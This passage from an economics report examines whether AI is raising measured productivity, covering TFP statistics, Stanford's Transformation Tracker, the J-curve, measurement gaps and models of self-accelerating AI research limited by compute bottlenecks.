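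The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers. By Syverson's method, using numbers of workers in place of hours, the additional 6 points raise national productivity growth by about 0.1 points. The FRED data imply that each worker in the sector produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. Weighting by output instead raises the estimate to about 0.4 points. Even that would be only about a tenth of the increase needed to bring growth in output per hour from its present rate to the middle of the threshold range.

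Some of the information sector's growth probably comes from buying equipment. The sector includes data centres, which use many servers and few staff. In 2024, its capital grew by 6.5 percent and its labour input shrank by 0.9 percent. Its output grew by 4.1 percent, but its total factor productivity (TFP) grew by only 0.8 percent. The 2026 figure may reflect the same pattern on a larger scale, but this can't be checked until BLS publishes the sector's TFP for that year, probably in late 2027.

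### Building data centres and using AI

AI affects GDP in two ways. Companies buy chips, buildings and power supplies for AI, which counts as investment in the year they spend the money. Other firms then use AI to produce more, or to produce the same amount at lower cost. Only this second effect is a productivity gain from AI, but the investment is much easier to see in the statistics.

U.S. GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's first estimate. The economist James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment contributed heavily to this growth, but much of the money went on imported goods, so the net contribution was more modest. The biggest change from the previous quarter came from inventories, goods that firms had produced but not sold.

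In November, the government raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth to 4.3 percent, nearly twice the second quarter's 2.2 percent. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to AI construction, software investment and consumer spending. Private demand, which excludes trade, inventories and government, grew even faster, at 5.8 percent. Americans were buying much more, but some of what they bought was imported.

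Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on chips from Taiwan. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the $6 billion of imports because GDP measures what a country produces itself. After this import offset, GDP rises by only $4 billion, mostly for American construction and equipment.

Even the 4 billion need not raise productivity, because it took builders and electricians hours of work to produce. If they produce about as much per hour as other workers, output per hour stays the same. Once the data centre opens, growth accounting treats the whole 10 billion as capital, including the imported chips, so a data centre that earned only an ordinary return would not change TFP.

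The construction boom had also made little difference to the total amount of capital by the end of 2025. BLS found that capital input grew by 2.7 percent that year, about the same as in each of the previous four. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, growth reached 3.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. AI spending is very large for a single technology, but a country's capital also includes its offices, factories, vehicles and existing software, which change slowly.

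### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

TFP and GDP can both miss part of a transformation, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker follows twelve indicators. Three come from Nordhaus's list of signs of an economic singularity. The others include interest rates, energy use and further measures of where capital is growing. The tracker checks whether each indicator's recent values look unusual compared with the past.

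The researchers fit a straight trend to each indicator's history, typically from 1997 to 2019, and measure how far and for how long the indicator strayed from it. They then simulate many possible versions of the years after 2019, assuming the indicator stays around its 2010 level and keeps fluctuating as before. An actual value higher than 95 percent of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. Values in the lowest fifth count against a transformation, and anything else is neutral. The researchers average each indicator over a year so that one unusual quarter can't determine the result.

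These were the results in July 2026:

| Verdict | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and output per hour; energy consumption; capital's share of the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any sector |
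| Evidence against | None |

The lab found no decisive evidence of transformation, though six of the twelve indicators point towards it and none points away. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators moved independently, two or three would reach "mild" or "strong" by chance, and about as many would count against transformation.

The six results are weaker evidence than they look, partly because several of the indicators overlap. Software, for example, appears in two of them. A bigger reason is that the simulations hold each trend at its 2010 level. An indicator that had risen by a third of a percentage point every year since 1997 would be more than five points above its 2010 level by 2026, which could easily count as strong evidence even though the indicator was rising no faster than before. The lab chose this method deliberately, because it considers the persistence of a trend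 to be evidence too. But both of its "strong" verdicts are for indicators that, by its own description, continue their historical upward trend. These indicators show that the economy has been moving in the direction that a transformation would take it, and that it was doing so long before useful chatbots existed.

The two supply-chain indicators trace a dollar spent on a product back through all the firms that helped to make it, and measure how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. If capital's share for electronics reached 100 percent, machines would be making machines without any paid human labour, which is the self-replicating economy that TFP could miss. In July 2026, that share was flat or falling slightly.

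### Why interest rates and capital's share might move first

Productivity can rise only after firms have changed how they work, but interest rates depend partly on what people expect, so they could rise years earlier. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer savers a higher return. In a simple textbook model, people might require a real return (the return after inflation) of 1 percent a year for waiting, plus one point for every point of expected consumption growth. If they came to expect growth of 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the real interest rate would rise from 3 percent to 11 percent. Useful AI would also make investment more profitable, and firms would bid up interest rates as they competed to borrow.

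The tracker uses the return on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. In July 2026, that return was high enough to count as "mild" evidence but not decisively outside its historical range. A rise of about one percentage point is far smaller than the textbook model would predict if most investors expected explosive growth. Most investors either don't expect such growth within ten years or haven't acted on that expectation.

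Real interest rates can rise for many other reasons. Governments may borrow more, or the Federal Reserve may raise its own rate to fight inflation, which Brown reports was 3.8 percent in October 2026. Borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up whether or not they turn out to be useful. Even a rise caused by expectations about AI could be ambiguous, because people who feared that AI would soon kill everyone would also see little point in saving. Rising rates are a reasonable warning of transformative AI, but they are a bad way to define its arrival because investors can be wrong.

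Capital's share of income could also rise before TFP growth does, because firms may replace workers with AI that is only slightly cheaper. A firm might pay $100 million a year in wages for office work, then replace the workers with AI that does the same work for $95 million. The saving is only 5 percent, so productivity barely changes, but $95 million a year now goes to the owners of chips, data centres and software instead of to workers. If many firms did this, capital's share would rise sharply while TFP growth stayed modest. TFP growth would pick up later, when AI became much cheaper or found new ways to do the work.

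Labour's share of business output has fallen to its lowest level on record, but it was already falling long before firms could have replaced office workers with AI, and there are other explanations for the latest drop. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent, while hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent after inflation. Profits per unit of output at corporations outside finance rose by 18.7 percent. Profits can rise like this when firms face little competition, or when sales pick up faster than wages, as often happens early in a boom. Growth accounting assigns whatever workers don't receive to capital, so capital's share would rise whether a company had automated its accounts department or just raised its prices.

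A breakdown by industry would help tell these explanations apart. If AI is the cause, capital's share should rise fastest in software, finance and professional services, where firms use the most AI, and rise faster after 2023 than before.

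## Why might productivity statistics react late or miss the change?

AI has improved very quickly, yet TFP grew by only 0.8 percent in 2025. Perhaps firms haven't learned to use AI well, so the gains don't exist yet. Or the gains might exist but be too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations, or take forms that the official accounts leave out. A forecaster who blames delay agrees with the economists that the economy hasn't changed much so far, while one who blames mismeasurement thinks it has.

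### Firms take years to reorganise

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) argues that such a gap is normal for a major technology. Firms need years to buy enough of the new machines to affect national figures, and then they must work out how to use them. Computers' share of business equipment levelled off at about 5 percent only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. The productivity boom ran from 1995 to 2004.

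Electricity was just as slow to raise productivity. American factories began to switch to modern alternating current around 1890, but at least half of them still had no electric power in 1919. Early adopters mostly saved a little on power. The big gains came when managers stopped driving all their machines from one central source and gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This layout took up to thirty years to spread. Output per hour grew slowly for about a quarter of a century, grew faster from 1915 to 1924, slowed again, and then grew by 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940.

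Individual firms also had to wait for the benefits of investing in computers, which peaked after about seven years. Companies that installed large planning systems usually spent several times as much on training and redesigning their work as on the hardware and software. Online shopping, which many people in the late 1990s expected to revolutionise retail, made up 0.2 percent of American retail sales in 1999 and was only approaching 10 percent two decades later.

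These cases show that long delays can precede large gains, but there are too few of them to predict how long AI will take. Today's slow growth is also a poor guide to whether growth in the 2030s will be slow or fast. In American data since 1948, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that TFP growth over one decade explained only about 2 percent of the variation in growth over the next.

### The productivity J-curve

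Reorganisation also distorts the statistics while it is under way. When a firm buys a server, statisticians record an investment. If its staff then spend a month learning to use the server, statisticians count their hours but usually not the valuable know-how the firm gains. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* that measured productivity growth will therefore be too low at first and too high later.

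Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, 10 of them stop making goods to redesign the firm's work around AI and train their colleagues. The firm gives up $1 million of output each year and gains know-how worth $2 million in total. In the third year, everyone returns to ordinary work and output rises to $11 million, $1 million above its original level. Of that increase, $300,000 is a normal 15 percent return on the know-how, and the other $700,000 is a true gain in productivity. Hours and equipment stay the same throughout.

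| Year | Measured output | Know-how produced | Measured productivity growth | True productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10m | none | | |
| 1 | $9m | $1m | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | $9m | $1m | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | $11m | none | +22% | +7% |

Statisticians would measure a 10 percent fall in productivity and then a 22 percent rise, when productivity had really risen by 7 percent. If they compared the third year with the year before the project, they would still overstate the gain, at 10 percent, because they would mistake the return on the know-how for greater efficiency. A country's TFP growth could likewise pass the economists' threshold partly because firms were collecting returns on reorganisation they had paid for years earlier.

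In a whole economy, firms reorganise at different times, so the dip would be shallower and last longer. The general formula is:

error in measured TFP growth = (return on hidden capital as a share of output × growth of hidden capital) − (hidden investment as a share of output × growth of hidden investment)

Hidden investment means spending on things like training and redesign, and hidden capital is the know-how it builds up. If firms keep hidden investment the same every year, the second term is zero, so statisticians underestimate growth mainly while hidden investment is rising fast.

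Companies invested an estimated $80 billion in self-driving cars, for example, between 2014 and 2017, when hardly anyone could ride in one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that if all that money paid for labour, it lowered measured growth in American output per hour by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The three economists use share prices to estimate hidden investment. Earlier research had found that each dollar of computers a firm owned was associated with as much as $12 of its market value, and they interpret most of the difference as know-how and other assets missing from the balance sheet. This method works only if investors value firms correctly. In a bubble, it would count investors' overoptimism as know-how, which is a serious weakness for anyone applying it to AI companies today.

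Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI was already lowering measured growth. GDP grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, a shortfall worth $107 billion in 2017. Hidden investment could explain this gap if firms had spent roughly $3 to $4 on reorganisation for every dollar of measured AI investment that year. The economists considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms invested much less in AI. Their formula also implies that if hidden investment had stayed at $107 billion in 2018, it would have hidden no growth that year. It would have had to double to hide half a point again.

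### How many years of data would it take?

Productivity growth would be noisy even if it were measured perfectly. In FRED's annual series, TFP growth averaged 0.86 percent from 1988 to 2025, and its standard deviation was larger than the average, at 1.07 percentage points.

Suppose true growth triples from 0.8 to 2.4 percent, the bottom of the economists' range, while its year-to-year variation stays the same. Averaging growth over *n* years reduces the standard deviation from 1.07 to 1.07 divided by the square root of *n*. An observer who accepts a 2.5 percent risk of a false alarm can announce a rise once average growth exceeds 0.8 percent by 1.96 of these reduced standard deviations.

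| Years of data | Average growth needed to announce a rise | Chance of detecting a rise to 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 32% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 56% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 74% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 96% |

The observer would need about four years of data to have a good chance of noticing the change and six to be nearly sure. If growth rose to 4 percent, the top of the range, the observer would have an 85 percent chance of noticing after one year and a 99 percent chance after two.

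This calculation treats each year as independent of the last, but good years sometimes come in runs, so it makes the test look more reliable than it is. TFP grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year from 2002 to 2005, enough to pass the four-year test, and then by only 0.3 percent in each of the next two years. Someone using the test would have announced a new era just as the boom ended.

Establishing that growth has tripled is also harder than noticing that it has risen. If measured growth averaged 2.4 percent over four years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4 percent. Narrowing that range to half a percentage point on either side would take about 18 years of data.

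Publishing each year's data adds nearly three months to the delay. If growth tripled at the start of 2027, the fourth year of data would arrive around March 2031. The wait used to be longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multifactor Productivity Trends, 2001* (2003) came out more than fifteen months after the end of the year it covered.

The first published figure may also change a lot. That 2003 release put TFP growth in 2001 at −1.0 percent, but the current series puts it at +0.4 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1991) reported growth of 2.6 percent for 1988, which would have met the economists' threshold, but the current figure is 1.1 percent. Some of these revisions reflect changes in BLS methods rather than corrected mistakes.

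More recent figures have changed too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) raised its estimate of TFP growth in private business in 2024 from 1.3 to 1.5 percent, and has since raised it to 1.6. For 2023, the Bureau's *Private Business Sector* gave 0.7 percent in April 2024. The current figure for private business excluding farms, which usually differs very little, is 1.6 percent. That revision, about 0.9 percentage points, is larger than a normal year's growth.

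### What the national accounts leave out

Coyle and Poquiz argue in a chapter for the 2025 conference on transformative AI that more years of data won't help if statisticians never count the gains. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise the argument, GDP was designed for an industrial economy and misses much of what AI provides, including free digital services and improvements in services tailored to each customer. Coyle and Poquiz recommend wider measures of welfare and real-time data.

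Free services are the simplest case. Suppose someone who used to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return now gets an equally good one from a free chatbot. Measured output falls by $300. Measured productivity need not fall, because the accountant's hours disappear from the figures too, but it doesn't rise to reflect the saving either. GDP also leaves out unpaid household work such as cooking and childcare. That work was worth as much as $2.5 trillion in the United States in 2010, but robots that made it easier would add to GDP mainly through their own sales.

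Improvements in quality are harder to measure. If a lawyer charges the same fee as last year but AI has made the advice twice as good, statisticians should record a fall in the price of advice and a rise in output, but they would have to know how much better the advice was. They can test a faster computer fairly easily, but there is no standard unit for measuring legal advice.

Some services have no market price, so statisticians value them by what they cost to provide, which is mostly wages. If AI lets a state school teach twice as much with the same staff, the school's measured output may barely change. The economist Tom Cunningham has drawn attention to this problem. The TFP series used for the threshold avoids it only by leaving such services out, since BLS excludes government, non-profit institutions and households from its measure of private business. A great improvement in state schools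 or non-profit hospitals would therefore not raise the series directly.

Statisticians also rely heavily on costs to value the research and software that companies produce for their own use. If an AI laboratory made twice as many discoveries on the same budget, the national accounts would therefore show about the same amount of research. The benefit would appear only later, when the laboratory or its customers used the discoveries to sell something.

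### Why a revolution can look smooth

Statisticians add up very different goods by weighting each one by its price. A good that becomes very cheap therefore counts for less. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that real GDP could grow smoothly through an enormous jump in technology, because the goods that didn't get cheaper would make up most of the total.

Suppose people spend 10 percent of their money on computing and 90 percent on haircuts. In one year the output of computing grows tenfold and its price falls by 95 percent, while the output and price of haircuts stay the same. The economy has grown by 90 percent measured at the old prices, but by only 5 percent at the new ones.

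Wentworth's argument assumes the new prices, but BLS uses an index that takes the geometric mean of the two results. In this example the index gives growth of 41 percent, which is far from smooth. The effect Wentworth describes, in which the same technological improvement adds less and less to GDP, appears afterwards. Spending on computing has halved, so a second year with the same improvement brings growth of 23 percent, and a third brings 12 percent.

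An economist could reply that further progress in computing should matter less. People who already have a thousand times as much computing as before may care more about another haircut than about more computing, and prices reflect this. Still, someone who used GDP to track the pace of technical change would wrongly conclude that progress in computing was slowing.

Wentworth prefers GDP at old prices as a guide to how strange the future would look to people today, just as GDP at 1960 prices gives some idea of how the present would look to someone from 1960. Philip Trammell, who surveyed growth models with Korinek, disagrees. He argues that if someone invented a cheap way to make caviar and a car that ran on it, GDP at old prices might rise enormously without the world looking very different.

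Trammell's own work concerns growth after full automation. Machines that do all the work could produce far more of every existing good and also invent new ones. Because a new good has no price in the year before it appears, a growth index can include later increases in its production but not the benefit of its introduction. If people kept moving their spending to the newest goods, measured growth might stay modest while their lives changed enormously. The effect of full automation on GDP growth is therefore ambiguous in theory, though this doesn't make slow growth likely.

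### How much could the statistics hide?

Economists can reasonably answer much of this by saying that if firms need twenty years to reorganise around AI, the transformation is still twenty years away, and low TFP growth accurately reflects the present. If transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, it has not arrived until that effect occurs. Similarly, a factory that still ran on steam in 1900 had not been transformed, even if its owner had read about electric motors.

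It is also too easy to blame weak productivity growth on delay. A firm that has wasted its money on AI looks much like a firm at the bottom of the J-curve, since both have spent heavily and have little to show for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that false hopes would be the simplest explanation for slow growth. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was wrong to expect in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that most firms attempting a reorganisation on this scale fail. Some successful uses of AI, such as trading software that makes money at other traders' expense, add little to national output.

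A claim about hidden gains is of little use if no statistic could be evidence against it. Supporters of the J-curve could make their claim testable by saying when the gains should appear. If AI follows the seven-year pattern of computers, firms that reorganised around it in 2025 should be clearly more productive than similar firms by about 2032. If they aren't, something other than delay probably explains the lack of measured gains.

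Mismeasurement is easier to test because it would have to be very large to hide a rise in annual TFP growth from 0.8 to 2.4 percent. Statisticians would have to miss another 1.6 percentage points of growth every year. After ten years, true TFP would be 27 percent higher and measured TFP only 8 percent higher, so they would be missing goods and services worth about 17 percent of the output they recorded.

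The national accounts have always left some things out, so omissions would hide faster productivity growth only if the accounts left out more each year. Several studies of the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004, using different data and methods, found that mismeasurement was not the main cause, even though smartphones and free online services spread widely in those years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' J-curve estimates, which adjust for hidden investment connected with computers and software, put the level of TFP 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. By these estimates, official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. The understatement would have to be about five times as large to hide a tripling of TFP growth.

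For hidden investment alone to keep faster growth out of the official figures, it would have to rise by at least 1.6 percent of output every year, reaching 8 percent by the fifth year and 16 percent by the tenth. By the fifth year, around one working hour in thirteen would go into training and reorganisation that produced nothing statisticians counted. An economy rushing to adopt AI might sustain this for a few years, but managers would notice so many people away from their usual work, and surveys could detect it long before it showed up in TFP. Once the spending levelled off, the hidden gains would start to appear in the official figures.

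## Can automated AI research keep accelerating itself?

Suppose AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic and the pace now stays constant. By late 2028, the company's models would be as good as the ones it would otherwise have had in late 2030. If better models instead speed up research further, and the models they help build speed it up again, decades of progress could arrive within a few years. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up fits both cases, but it would be much more worrying in the second.

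*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds staff or chips. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because AI may not get better at finding ideas as fast as ideas get harder to find, or research may run short of something that AI researchers can't supply, such as chips. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion.

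### The software feedback loop

In the simplest model, a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all its research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before.

The return to research, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. If *A* is efficiency and *E* is all the research done so far, both set to 1 at the start, then:

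*A* = *E*^*r*

The research done each month is proportional to *A*, and therefore to *E*^*r*. The growth rate of cumulative effort is this amount divided by *E*, so it is proportional to *E*^(*r* − 1). It rises over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

To double its cumulative research effort, the laboratory must do as much research as it has already done. If its AI workforce has also doubled since the last doubling of effort, this takes as long as before. If the workforce has more than doubled, it takes less time, and progress accelerates. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

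| Return to research | 1st doubling | 4th doubling | 7th doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 2 years 2 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 17.5 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With a return of 0.75, the laboratory eventually reaches that level, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With a return of 1.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 29 months, so it must stop holding before then, because software can't do unlimited work on a fixed number of chips.

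The model also assumes that each improvement helps research immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. If every improvement required a three-month training run, the seventh doubling could not take six weeks.

Another simplification is that AI does all the research. As long as some tasks still need people, those tasks limit total research output, however many AI researchers there are. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology therefore both gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

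### How high is the return?

When research effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate. Economists can then estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. They stress how uncertain this is and list several other estimates of efficiency growth. The next table converts these estimates into returns, assuming that effort triples every year.

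| Estimate of software progress | Efficiency gain per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the figure used above | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The threshold lies near the middle of this range. Growth in effort is uncertain too. If effort only doubled each year, every return in the table would be about 1.6 times as high, and the estimate for the largest models would move from below the threshold to above it. Past data therefore can't show which side of the threshold AI research is on. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reach a similar conclusion in Epoch AI's 2025 article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They doubt that researchers' effort is all that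 matters, but if it is, they consider a runaway loop about as likely as not.

Software efficiency, like total factor productivity (TFP), is a residual. Researchers estimate it from the improvement in models that extra training compute doesn't explain. But some of the best algorithms help much more in large models than in small ones, so part of the past gain may have depended on the growing supply of chips. A laboratory that automated its research without adding chips might then find good algorithms that it couldn't fully use. Cunningham and colleagues mention a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have looked for algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more chips, and with fewer chips they might have found different algorithms.

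Better software can make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. To account for this, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which is roughly 15 percent more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

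The true gain has probably been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than that model. In the document for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to 9 percent per point over 16 points. Even this is likely to be too high, because it rests on self-reports and labour is only part of research effort. If chips for experiments matter as much as labour, making researchers four times as fast only doubles research effort, a gain of about 4 percent per point.

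These figures are compatible with METR's doubling, because AI can make research much faster than in 2024 even if each further improvement adds too little to keep the acceleration going.

However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, while Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth shows that OpenAI's researchers find these tools useful, but it doesn't prove that each additional hour of use is worth much.

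Research could also accelerate sharply and then stop accelerating. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from computations that AI can make cheaper, and half from computations it can't improve. Even if AI made the first half free, training would still cost half as much as before, so efficiency would double once, with no further gains from that source. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where researchers can check results easily, as when they make existing software run faster, and some of that software is already close to its limit. A program that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In its early months, a spurt might look much like the start of an explosion.

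### The need for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well more thinking can substitute for more experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. With today's labour, compute and research output all set to 1, and *w* as the weight on compute, the standard formula is:

research output = [*w* × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *w*) × labour^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

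With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights, the power on labour is (0.7 − 1)/0.7, or about −0.43. Because this power is negative, the labour term shrinks toward zero as labour grows without limit, leaving only the compute term, 0.5, inside the brackets. The outer power is 0.7/(0.7 − 1), or about −2.33, and 0.5 to the power of −2.33 is 5.04. So an unlimited number of researchers working with today's chips could raise research output only about fivefold.

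Most of that gain comes early. Ten times as much labour raises output 2.4-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it 3.7-fold.

For any elasticity below 1, the limit is (1/*w*)^(σ/(1 − σ)), and it is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Elasticity | Weight on compute: one-third | One-half | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 81 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.9 | about 20,000 | 512 | 38 |
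| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The weights represent how scarce each input is now. Laboratories' chip stocks have grown faster than their staff in recent years, so research labour may now be the scarcer input. If so, the weight on compute should be below one-half, and the limit would be higher.

Erdil and Barnett take the figure of 0.7 from a 2014 study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argue that an elasticity this low would make a software-only explosion "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved even tenfold. They also point out that AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress of the software fields they compared, each about three- or fourfold a year, as one would expect if progress depended on experiments. Better programming tools have also automated much of the coding in other sciences without causing an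 explosion there. Erdil and Barnett admit that all this evidence is low-quality and can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research.

The loop would still matter if it could make research at most five times as fast, because research at that speed could produce several years' progress in its first year. But with the number of chips fixed, progress would then slow down, as new ideas became harder to find and each extra researcher added less.

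Experiments can matter even without a fixed limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for explosive growth at each elasticity, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers. Above an elasticity of 1, the simple rule holds and the return to research must exceed 1. At exactly 1, the return must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight. With equal weights, that threshold is 2, and only the highest estimate in the earlier table exceeds it. Below 1, growth becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

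### Can researchers get around a shortage of chips?

The research organisation Forethought argues against the bottleneck in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It objects to the manufacturing figure partly because the data cover too little. Such studies usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, whereas automated AI research could multiply labour thousands of times while the number of chips stayed the same. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one.

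Manufacturers also tend to find better ways to combine labour and machines when they have time to adapt, so long-run estimates of the elasticity are higher than short-run ones. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could reorganise their own work within days or weeks. It also finds a low limit implausible because a huge number of brilliant researchers could choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop failing ones early. A washing-machine factory can't make these savings. Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which with equal weights means a limit of at least 32.

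These are good reasons to give the 0.7 figure little weight. They are weaker evidence that the true figure is close to 1, because Forethought relies largely on its own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers about what would be possible.

Forethought's most important reply is that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs, researchers and experiments, then grow together, and the condition for continued acceleration is again a return above 1. A sceptic can answer that the only useful experiments are on models nearly as large as the best, and that better software doesn't increase the number of these that the chips can run. Forethought replies that progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because the largest training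 runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more compute per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58 and no bottleneck. But when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

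The same data can support either side, depending on which experiments matter. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company spent one-third as much compute on research as on training every year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. A laboratory could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

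METR's more recent assessment, which provides evidence from inside a laboratory, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz adds that it saw no strong diminishing returns either, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most here. That finding would also be consistent with a fivefold limit. If Anthropic's algorithms are improving about 2.5 times as fast as they did before AI helped, that pace is only half the limit, and the company keeps adding chips, which raises the limit.

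Forecasters who have studied the loop mostly expect the acceleration to neither die out quickly nor continue without limit. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That growth would take a little over five years at ninefold a year, the rate in Anthropic's example of normal progress. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put the chance of making more than three years' progress in one year at about 60 percent, and more than ten years' progress at about 20 percent.

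Others expected less. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Both groups answered before the speed-up that METR later measured at Anthropic, and would probably give higher numbers now.

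### Cotra's extrapolation

In November 2026, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. Cotra reasons that AI will keep speeding researchers up as it improves, so if they can already do a year's work in a month, they will soon need even less time.

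A simple example shows how this could lead to such an early date. Suppose a laboratory works at twice its old pace, so that a year's worth of progress takes six months, and each further year's worth doubles the pace again. The next year's worth then takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on. The sum of 6, 3, 1.5 and so on is 12 months, so any amount of progress would fit into a year. If each step took 10 percent less time than the last instead of 50 percent, the laboratory would make only a little over two years' progress in the first year, hardly more than the two years it would make with no compounding.

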